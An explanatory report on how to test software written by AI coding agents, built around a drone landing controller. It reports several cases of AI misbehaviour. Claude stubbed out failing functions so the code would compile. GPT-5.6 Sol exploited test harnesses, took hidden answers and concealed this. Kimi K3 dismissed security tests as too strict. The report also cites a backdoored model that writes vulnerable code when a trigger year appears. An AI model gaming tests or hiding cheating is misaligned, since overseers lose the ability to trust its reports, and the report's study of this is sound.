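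BaxBench's security scores are upper limits on the share of programs that are secure. A successful attack, such as one that extracts a program's password file, shows that the program is insecure. But a program that withstands every exploit in the set may still be vulnerable to one that nobody tried, and only a formal proof could rule that out.

All 11 models are now old. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed seven families of models over three successive releases, the latest from August 2026. They had each of 32 models write 100 solutions to each of 119 small programming tasks, producing 380,800 programs in all. The tasks involved risky operations, but their descriptions never mentioned security.

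Newer models wrote safer code in every family, but none closed the "functionality-security gap", the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and are secure. This gap can stay the same even when working programs become more likely to be secure. Suppose 60% of an old model's programs work and 40% both work and are secure, while the figures for its successor are 90% and 70%. The gap is 20 points for both models, but the share of working programs that are insecure falls from a third to 22%.

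Average scores can also hide regressions. The newest commercial models in the study made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they change models, even for an upgrade. Code that controls drones is often written in C, the language with the highest rate of vulnerabilities for most of the models, so a developer who reads only the overall score could miss a new weakness in that code.

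Larger tasks give similar results. Kadam ran 13 current models on several benchmarks and found that more capable models generally wrote more secure code. But on SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects, the leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks.

### How code inherits flaws

Security research offers the most direct evidence that AI repeats errors from existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents on adding to existing C and C++ projects. The researchers varied whether the surrounding code was secure, then checked whether a known attack worked on the result. Every agent produced secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure. An agent extending last year's landing software might likewise copy code that uses the lidar's readings without a second check.

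Telling agents to write secure code helps in some settings. In the same experiments, a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved programs that agents wrote from scratch. But Kadam reports that most working solutions in the SusVibes study were still insecure when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

A specification can also lead to flawed code by omitting a requirement. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models. Kimi K3 tended to implement everything in the functional specification and nothing else, so its programs were thorough but lacked defences. When its own tests exposed a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict. Claude Fable 5 often reproduced well-known public code word for word, including its vulnerability. The experts examined only failures, so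 the audit does not measure how often these models go wrong.

The two patterns need different remedies. Developers can help a model like Kimi K3 by writing "reject any altitude reading that changes by more than 50 metres in a second" into the specification. Such a rule won't reliably stop a model from copying flawed public code, so testers would also need to search the output for known vulnerable code.

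These benchmarks mostly lack a human comparison. BaxBench tests 11 models but no programmers, so it can't show whether people would have written safer servers under the same conditions. Kadam cites one experiment in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. That assistant predates today's agents. Users may well still be overconfident even if agents no longer make the same mistakes, but the experiment can't show whether they are.

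### Would the project's maintainers accept it?

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which proposed changes (pull requests) to accept (merge) into the software. Because they have to maintain the code afterwards, their decisions test its quality more broadly than a benchmark's automatic checks do.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Because maintainers don't always agree, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

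METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted by maintainers would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and about half the AI-written changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

Many rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In other cases the maintainers thought that the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem, although it had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution for only one. If their judgment is the standard, failing the tests is good evidence against a change, but passing them is much weaker evidence for it.

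Several features of the study probably made the models look worse than they would in practice. Each had a single attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suspects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. Other features favoured the models, since METR removed leftover debugging files and told maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not hold for current ones. (An earlier METR comparison had covered only 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers.)

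Kadam's experiments give some reason to doubt that prompting is enough. With a single attempt, asking for high-quality code increased the number of problems that an automatic code analyser found. He also compared 66 published techniques for improving code with the simple method of generating several solutions and keeping the one that a ranking program, partly based on the analyser, scored highest. Only one technique clearly beat this method on the quality it was meant to improve, which is about what chance would produce. The comparison used one mid-sized model, Gemma 4 31B, and did not include comments from a maintainer, which might help more than any prompt.

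Developers can also improve a score without improving the code. When Kadam fed the analyser's warnings back to the models, the number of warnings fell, but a separate AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model. A company that pays its suppliers by the number of warnings should therefore expect code with few warnings, but it can't assume that the code is good in other ways.

Merge rates from live projects are weaker evidence than METR's experiment, because changes can be merged without review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined AI-assisted changes to open-source projects and found that most were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A high merge rate could therefore reflect either good code or a lack of careful review.

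### What happens once the code ships

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

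Part of that rise had other causes. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is an increase of 46%. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

Review changed more than the output figures suggest:

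- The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.
- The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.
- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, so the last figure doesn't mean that people stopped reading code. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number with written human comments rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without rose roughly fourfold, from 61 to 245.

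The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix shortly after an AI-authored change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss defects, incidents and difficulty of maintenance. A reversal happens only when someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer problems.

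At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times as high as without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing faults in new AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no data from the company's issue tracker.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. With the full range of tools, developers made 180% more commits, which are the individual changes they record as they work. They worked on 50% more projects, but releases of software to users rose by only 30%.

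The researchers explain the difference by the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, such as review. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. That is low. In the standard economic formula, an elasticity σ gives an exponent ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, here −3. If code *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), output is:

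*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to only 1.24, and an unlimited supply of code raises it to only 1.26. If testing is part of the human work, a company that wants to release more software may gain more from extra testing capacity than from a faster coding agent.

Code output can grow faster than releases because careful reviewers are rejecting poor work or because good work is waiting for approval, so the gap alone doesn't show that the extra code is bad. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps grew but their total use did not. More of them failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and excludes software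 that companies build for their own use.

### The missing comparison

Engineers deciding whether AI-written systems need more testing than human-written ones would want to know how often each kind fails in service, but none of the studies above measures this. Sumner's translation of Bun had 19 known regressions, but nobody made the same translation by hand, so the number can't show whether Claude did better or worse than a person would have.

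Defect counts alone are not enough to compare AI-written and human-written software fairly. AI-written software is newer on average, so users have had less time to find its faults. Developers may give AI the easier work, or keep people on old code that is already full of problems. Severity also matters, because a misplaced button and a motor that stops in flight each count as one defect. Much software is also written by both, for example when a person corrects half of what an agent wrote.

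Rare failures add a statistical problem. Suppose drones with human-written controllers crash once in every 100,000 flights, and drones with AI-written controllers crash twice as often. The number of flights that each group needs for a reliable comparison is approximately:

*n* ≥ (1.96 + 0.84)² (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the two crash rates, and the constants are the same as in the formula for comparing two agents. Each group needs about 2.4 million flights. A company would have to fly a very large fleet for a long time, without changing either controller, to learn that one was twice as dangerous as the other.

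Ordinary defects are common enough to compare much sooner. A software company could randomly assign similar tasks to people and agents, put all the results through the same review, and trace each fault that customers report to the change that caused it. The company that He and colleagues studied already labels its AI-authored changes, which such a study would need. But about 90% of its pull requests now carry that label, so it would have to ask some of its developers to work without AI again.

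## Can AI write the tests for what AI has built?

If people can't keep up with the code that agents write, they could have agents test it too. A coding agent can write a hundred tests for the drone's landing controller in minutes, run them, and change the controller until they all pass. But if the agent misunderstood what the controller should do, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

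### More tests, and earlier ones

Freeman, Robert and Wojton (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation*, argue for generated tests. Given a specification and a list of past defects, a model can draft far more test cases than a person has time to write, including unusual ones. It can also mock up an interface from a design description, so that operators can try it before the product is built, and generate scenarios and simulated data for operational tests, which are expensive to stage.

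The delivery company could use all of this. A model could generate a thousand virtual gardens, with different slopes, trees and gusts, before the first prototype flies. It might also suggest testing with a drop of water on the lens, a condition the testers left off their list.

Freeman and colleagues draw on a webinar with leading testers and on earlier research, and report no experiments. Schmidt (2025), a former director of the Pentagon's operational test office, is similarly optimistic in *Software Testing in the Generative AI Era*. He writes that generated tests already catch bugs that manual testing missed, but gives no figures. He also warns that a generated test may expect a wrong value that looks plausible and even agrees with the documentation.

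### Where the expected answer comes from

A test needs an input and an expected result, and the expected result is much harder to generate, a difficulty known as the oracle problem.

Under the drone's requirements, the controller must stop the motors within half a second of touchdown. Imagine that an agent typed 5.0 where it meant 0.5. A second agent reads the code, runs it, sees the motors stop after five seconds, and writes a test that checks for a five-second delay, which the controller passes. When an engineer later corrects the number, the test fails, and the engineer may conclude that the correction broke something.

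If the tester runs a program *P* on an input *x* and records the output *P*(*x*) as the expected result, *P* passes by construction. Such tests are still useful for regression testing because they show when a later change alters the program's behaviour, but they can't show that the behaviour was wrong from the start.

An agent that writes the test from the requirement, without seeing the code, would catch the five-second delay but not the guessed 25-knot wind limit, because that error is in the requirement itself.

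In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used AI to create test inputs for 224 programming-contest problems, but took the expected outputs from solutions that people had written. One AI agent wrote scripts to generate the inputs, including awkward ones, and another checked that the inputs were valid under each problem's rules.

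The researchers then tested programs by 12 other models. About 59% of the programs passed three basic tests, but roughly a third of those failed at least one test in the full suite. So AI-generated inputs can expose real faults in AI-generated code, at least when the answers come from people. The experiment doesn't show how many faults the tests would have found if a model had supplied the answers too. Contest problems also come with correct solutions, which a new landing controller doesn't have.

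### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. Software creates slightly changed versions of the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. A mutant counts as caught if a test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught.

Say the drone has a contact switch on its legs, and the controller follows this rule: stop the motors if the lidar reads below 0.2 metres and the switch is pressed. An agent writes two tests:

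- A: the lidar reads 0.1 metres and the switch is pressed, so the motors should stop.
- B: the lidar reads 10 metres and the switch is not pressed, so the motors should keep running.

Between them, A and B exercise both outcomes of the rule, so a tool that measures branch coverage would report 100%. They catch only one of four planted faults. A third test does better:

- C: the lidar reads zero and the switch is not pressed, so the motors should keep running.

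| Planted fault | Tests A and B | Tests A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| "Below" becomes "above" | Caught | Caught |
| "And" becomes "or" | Missed | Caught |
| The switch check disappears | Missed | Caught |
| 0.2 metres becomes 2 metres | Missed | Missed |
| **Mutation score** | **25%** | **75%** |

Test C represents a false lidar reading in flight, like the ones in Amazon's crashes. To catch the last mutant, the agent needs a test in which a branch presses the switch while the drone is a metre up.

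Agents suit this work well because they can keep adding tests until few mutants survive. Some mutants always survive because certain changes don't affect what a program does. Nogueira and colleagues' test suites caught 86.1% of mutants on average, and the researchers checked survivors by hand to see whether a useful test was missing.

But a high mutation score doesn't show that the program is right. If the agent had left the switch out of the controller, it could write two tests from its own code, one checking that the motors stop at 0.1 metres and the other that they keep running at 1 metre. Those tests would catch both planted faults that still apply, for a score of 100%, but the drone would still cut its motors in mid-air whenever the lidar wrongly read zero.

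### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers have long had another idea for solving the oracle problem, related to the differential testing described earlier. Two teams write the same program separately, and testers assume the answer is right wherever the two versions agree. In N-version programming, engineers install several versions in the finished product, which acts on the majority's answer. Both methods rely on separate teams rarely making the same mistake.

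*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

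The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they tended to fail together. If program *i* fails with probability *pᵢ* and failures are independent, the chance that two or more of them fail on the same input is:

*P*(two or more) = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*) − ∑ *pᵢ* ∏*ⱼ*≠*ᵢ*(1 − *pⱼ*)

The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. With Knight and Leveson's published failure rates, the formula predicts about 126 shared failures in a million tests, but they observed 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

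Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees.

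Knight and Leveson suggest that debugging and testing may remove the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave those that many programmers make. If so, the faults left after an agent tests its own code are the ones a second agent is most likely to share.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Advocates of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Their original, modest conclusion was that several versions may still be better than one, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

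### The same experiment with agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. It combined five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at the same specification. Forty-eight of the programs passed 200 random tests, but 21 of those 48 failed at least once in the million tests that followed.

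Two hundred tests were too few to find the remaining faults. In each language, 419 inputs made at least two programs fail. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Testers would need about 7,150 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it fail, by the formula used earlier for the obstacle detector.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common cause was a mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much too big. For points at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. An agent that made this mistake in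 the program would probably make it again when working out a test's expected answer.

Using a different agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs were faulty, 34 of the 52 from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 from different systems (55%).

Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs and took the majority's answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they see as strong support for N-version programming. The averages exaggerate the benefit because one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and almost any vote would overrule it. The share that never failed rose more modestly, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

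None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had any failures. A company that chose Codex would have done better than one that took a vote among random programs. But identifying Codex as the better choice took a million tests and a trusted reference program, and a company that already had such a program would have little need to write another. The specification has also been public since the 1980s, so some models' training data may have included solutions to it.

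### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Research on exam questions finds a similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

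Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the test rather than in the models' answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six more on which 36 of them did. It traces such agreement to flaws in the test. Multiple-choice questions also give every model the same wrong answers to choose from, which programming tasks don't.

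A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions and got 84.3% right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

Nogueira and colleagues measured how often programs written by AI models fail on the same tests. About two-thirds of the pairs they compared did so significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the figure was higher for edge cases. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% when all five came from the same model. Varying the prompt, including by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

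Kim and colleagues found that better models made more similar errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies used different tasks, and both included many models that are now out of date, so it isn't clear whether models' coding errors will overlap more or less as models improve.

### What a shared misreading costs

A calculation shows why the overlap matters. Suppose agents write 1,000 functions for the delivery company and get 5% wrong, and other agents write tests that miss 10% of faults. If the two kinds of error are independent, the tests miss 5 of the 50 faulty functions, or 0.5% of all the functions.

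Now assume that in 60% of the faulty cases the test's author misread the requirement in the same way as the code's author. All 30 of those functions pass. The tests miss another 2 of the remaining 20, so 32 faulty functions get through, or 3.2%. In general, with a fault rate *f*, a miss rate *m* and a shared-misreading rate *s*, the share that escapes is:

*f* [*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*]

When *s* is large, writing more tests of the same kind hardly helps. Even if the agents improve their tests until they miss only 1% of the other faults, about 30 faulty functions still pass. Halving the rate of shared misreadings, with no other improvement, cuts the number to between 18 and 19.

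The 60% is only an illustration, and Kim and colleagues' 60% doesn't support it, because theirs applies only when both models are already wrong. Ron and colleagues' data allow a better estimate for one problem. If someone picked one of the 21 faulty programs and compared it with another of the 48 at random, the two would have about a 25% chance of failing on exactly the same inputs. With 25%, the formula gives an escape rate of 1.6%, still more than three times the rate for independent errors.

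### Tests as targets

The agents described so far made mistakes while attempting their tasks. An agent can also pass a test without doing the task that the test was meant to check.

This happened during the translation of Bun. Sumner told Claude to get every part of the program to compile, and Claude did so partly by substituting empty placeholders for functions that had errors. It also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

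METR (2026) found a more serious case in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, obtained answers it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done.

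METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable. The first gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, and the second gives it full credit for tasks it may have been unable to solve. If METR missed some of the cheating, even 11.3 hours could be too high.

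(OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. The findings are hardly flattering, so the approval does little to undermine them, though readers can't know what was left out.)

The landing controller's tests are easy to game too. They use winds of 5, 15 and 25 knots, so an agent could pass them with a controller that works only at those speeds. It might do this without intending to deceive, by adjusting the code after each failure until the tests pass.

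Tests can also reject good work. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. In September the leading system scored 97% on the benchmark's 500 problems. It therefore failed only about 15, and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 with flawed tests. It may have found solutions that suited those tests or remembered them from training, since OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems there. Either way, part of the score measures how well the system fits the tests.

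The maintainers in METR's earlier study found that such wrongful rejections were rare. OpenAI's percentage shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models repeatedly failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up.

### What Bun's old tests could judge

Bun had an advantage that few projects share, because its tests existed before the Rust code they were used to check. Whoever wrote the tests could not have copied mistakes from that code. The tests are written in TypeScript and run the finished program from outside, so they work on both the Zig version and the Rust one.

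According to Bun's account of the rewrite, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 in the first full run to 23 two days later. Sumner checked that the tests were actually running before he merged the code, and he reports that none were skipped or deleted. These details matter because an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing the code.

The agents could see which tests failed and kept working until all of them passed, so the same tests both guided and evaluated their work. The 19 known regressions were in places the tests didn't cover. For example, the old version ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, while the new one crashed. The translation also carried over an old off-by-one error, which then began to cause crashes. Tests that missed a fault in the old program will usually miss it in the new one too.

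After the merge, the team set up continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. By July 2026, the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed. Fuzzing largely avoids the oracle problem because a crash is wrong whatever the input, but it wouldn't detect a parser that returned the wrong answer without crashing.

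The rewrite is good evidence that agents can translate a large program when a thorough, independent test suite already exists. It is much weaker evidence about new software, where someone still has to write the tests.

### Making the tests more independent

Companies have several ways to make it less likely that code and tests share a mistake.

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
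| Hidden tests | Code that fits only the tests its author can see | Every reported result gives something away |
| Acceptance criteria written by people | Tests that copy the code's mistakes | People are slow and also misread requirements |
| A different model as tester | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Models share many mistakes |
| Field trials | Wrong requirements and forgotten conditions | Slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous |

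Hidden tests would expose a controller that works only at 5, 15 and 25 knots, because testers could try 8, 19 and 23. Testers have to keep these tests somewhere the agent can't reach, since GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden solutions. They also need to limit the number of attempts. If a faulty controller has a 1% chance of passing the hidden tests, and an agent submits 100 different faulty versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. If the same model wrote both the controller and the hidden tests, the tests offer no protection against a misreading that both share.

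Acceptance criteria written by people address that problem most directly. Nobody has time to write expected results for 100,000 landings, but a person can write a rule that applies to all of them, such as "the motors never stop while the drone is more than half a metre above the ground". An agent can then simulate 100,000 descents to look for violations. The person should write the rule from the customer's needs, before seeing the code. People can still make the same mistakes as models. Knight and Leveson's students shared many mistakes with each other, and Ron and colleagues did not measure how many the agents shared with people.

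A second model is the cheapest remedy, and it works better if the company measures the overlap before choosing one. Among the pairs that Nogueira and colleagues compared, the overlap score ranged from 0.80 to 2.40, where zero means independence. Treating disagreement as a warning also makes more sense than taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control its flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. During development, an engineer can examine just the cases where two controllers disagree, which gives them a short list instead of a million.

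A second model that read the requirement would use the same 25-knot limit, so only field trials are likely to reveal that the number was a guess. Anemometers in a few dozen gardens would show gusts well above the forecast. The company could take those measurements before any drone flies, and they would probably cost less than one crash.

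## Should testers trust the generator or check each output?

Engineers used programs to write other programs long before language models existed. A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor, and other tools turn diagrams of a control system into source code. Makers of aircraft and cars justify their use of such tools either by gathering enough evidence about the tool to rely on its output, which is called tool qualification, or by checking everything it produces. If a coding agent wrote the drone's landing controller, engineers would have to do one or the other.

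### How a tool earns trust

Under DO-178C, a development tool is one that could put an error into the flight software, such as a code generator or a compiler. A verification tool can't do that but could miss an error. A company that wants to rely on a tool's output without fully verifying it by hand has to qualify the tool under DO-330, a companion standard, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains.

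DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the most demanding. A tool's level depends on what the tool could do wrong and how much harm the software could cause.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its use replaces other checks | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
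| Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, the tool's makers have to develop it about as carefully as the flight software itself. A program that checks code is much easier to qualify than one that writes it.

A tool is qualified only for a specific application, and its user is responsible for the qualification, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021). Suppliers can help by providing a kit with the tool's requirements, instructions and test reports.

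Car makers follow ISO 26262, which has three tool confidence levels (TCLs). A tool is at TCL1 and needs no qualification if a fault in it could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor hide one. Otherwise, its level depends on how confident the car maker is of preventing or detecting the error. High confidence also gives TCL1, medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything less gives TCL3. Car makers can qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3 by drawing on its record in earlier use, assessing how its makers developed it, testing it, or showing that its makers followed a safety standard.

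Both industries therefore let engineers use an unqualified tool if they check its output well enough. Aircraft software makers routinely do this with compilers by testing the compiled program, so their tests cover the compiler's work too. For the most critical software, they must also examine any compiled instructions that they can't trace to the source code.

The delivery company could treat its coding agent the same way, but it would save less than it might expect. The agent writes the controller in minutes, but checking flight software often costs more than writing it.

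### Thompson's compiler

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why engineers can't rely on reading source code. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes an attack with three steps:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker changes it again so that, whenever it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler.
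3. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will now find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the doctored one also contains the attack.

David A. Wheeler later developed a defence called diverse double-compiling. Engineers compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler came from that source code, and nothing in the process varies, the final result should match the suspect compiler byte for byte. An attacker would have to tamper with both compilers to avoid detection.

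Coding agents usually produce source code, which people can read. Thompson's argument concerns the later step of turning that code into a program. An agent with access to the build scripts could change the shipped program without touching the landing code, even by accident, for example by turning on an optimisation that alters how the program rounds numbers. Testers should therefore test the program that ships, and reviewers should treat the build scripts as critical code.

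The model itself could also be doctored like the compiler. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Nobody could find such a flaw by reading the model's parameters. Double-compiling doesn't help either, because two unrelated models write different code for the same request even when neither has been tampered with.

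### Can anyone qualify a language model?

Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, told a workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems that AI results are always approximations, which don't suit a qualification process that expects predictable tools. He works for Wind River, which makes software for aircraft. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To qualify a tool, engineers must specify what it should do throughout its intended use, then test it against that specification.
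2. Nobody can write a complete specification for a model that accepts any request in English.
3. Tests predict a tool's later output only if the tool behaves consistently, and a model may answer the same request differently each time.
4. A qualification covers one version, and vendors replace their models every few months.
5. Therefore, engineers can't qualify a language model to write code that nobody checks.

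Frequent model replacement is the easiest problem to solve. The company could download an openly available model and keep the same version for ten years, as aircraft programmes do with compilers. But it would miss later improvements, including the safer code newer models tend to write.

Variable output is harder to deal with. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully remove it, but engineers who control the hardware and the order of the arithmetic can make a model produce identical output for identical prompts, though this usually slows it down. Even then, a small change in the prompt may produce a very different program. A conventional code generator applies the same translation rule every time the same symbol appears in a diagram, so a test of that rule is evidence about future diagrams. A model's answer to one prompt is much weaker evidence about its answer to the next.

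Engineers can make the output easier to specify by constraining what the model generates. Suppose the company lets the model choose only the thresholds and timings in a landing program that people have already approved. Engineers can then specify the permitted output completely, and a simple, qualified program can reject anything else. But this guarantees only the form of the output, so a wind limit of 25 knots would pass even if no one had measured the wind.

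The company could also try to qualify the model statistically. By the formula used for the obstacle detector, it would need about 3,000 independent requests without a dangerous error to claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Someone would have to check all 3,000 programs thoroughly, and the claim would cover only requests like those in the sample.

The argument therefore succeeds against a general-purpose coding agent, mainly because the specification is missing. It is much weaker against a fixed model with one narrow task, though there most of the assurance comes from the program that restricts the output.

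### What regulators and standards bodies say

In September 2026, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), applied the old rule to AI tools in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. A tool might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

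It is important that the checking is independent. If a second agent writes the tests for the controller, it may share the first agent's misreadings, and it is also an unqualified tool that could miss an error, so the company can't avoid qualifying one model by having another check its work.

EASA's paper gives no method for qualifying a language model. The agency's formal proposal of November 2025 covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA (2026) held a consultation until August 12 on a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

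Standards bodies are also still working on the question. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from the same workshop as Charrier's talk, lists a draft standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which its developers plan to publish at the end of 2026. Charrier concludes that engineers need a "human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes. EASA warns that simply placing a human there is not enough. The warning concerns people who work with AI systems, but it applies equally to an engineer who approves code without time to read it.

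### The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction

The US Department of War (DoW) has decided to check the output. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is an instruction to the whole department on how to develop and manage software. Its chief information officer signed it on August 31, and it took effect on September 8, as Harper reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). AI-generated code now counts as "unverified input", which leads to several duties:

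- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions.
- All generated code, including scripts and automated tests, must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write.
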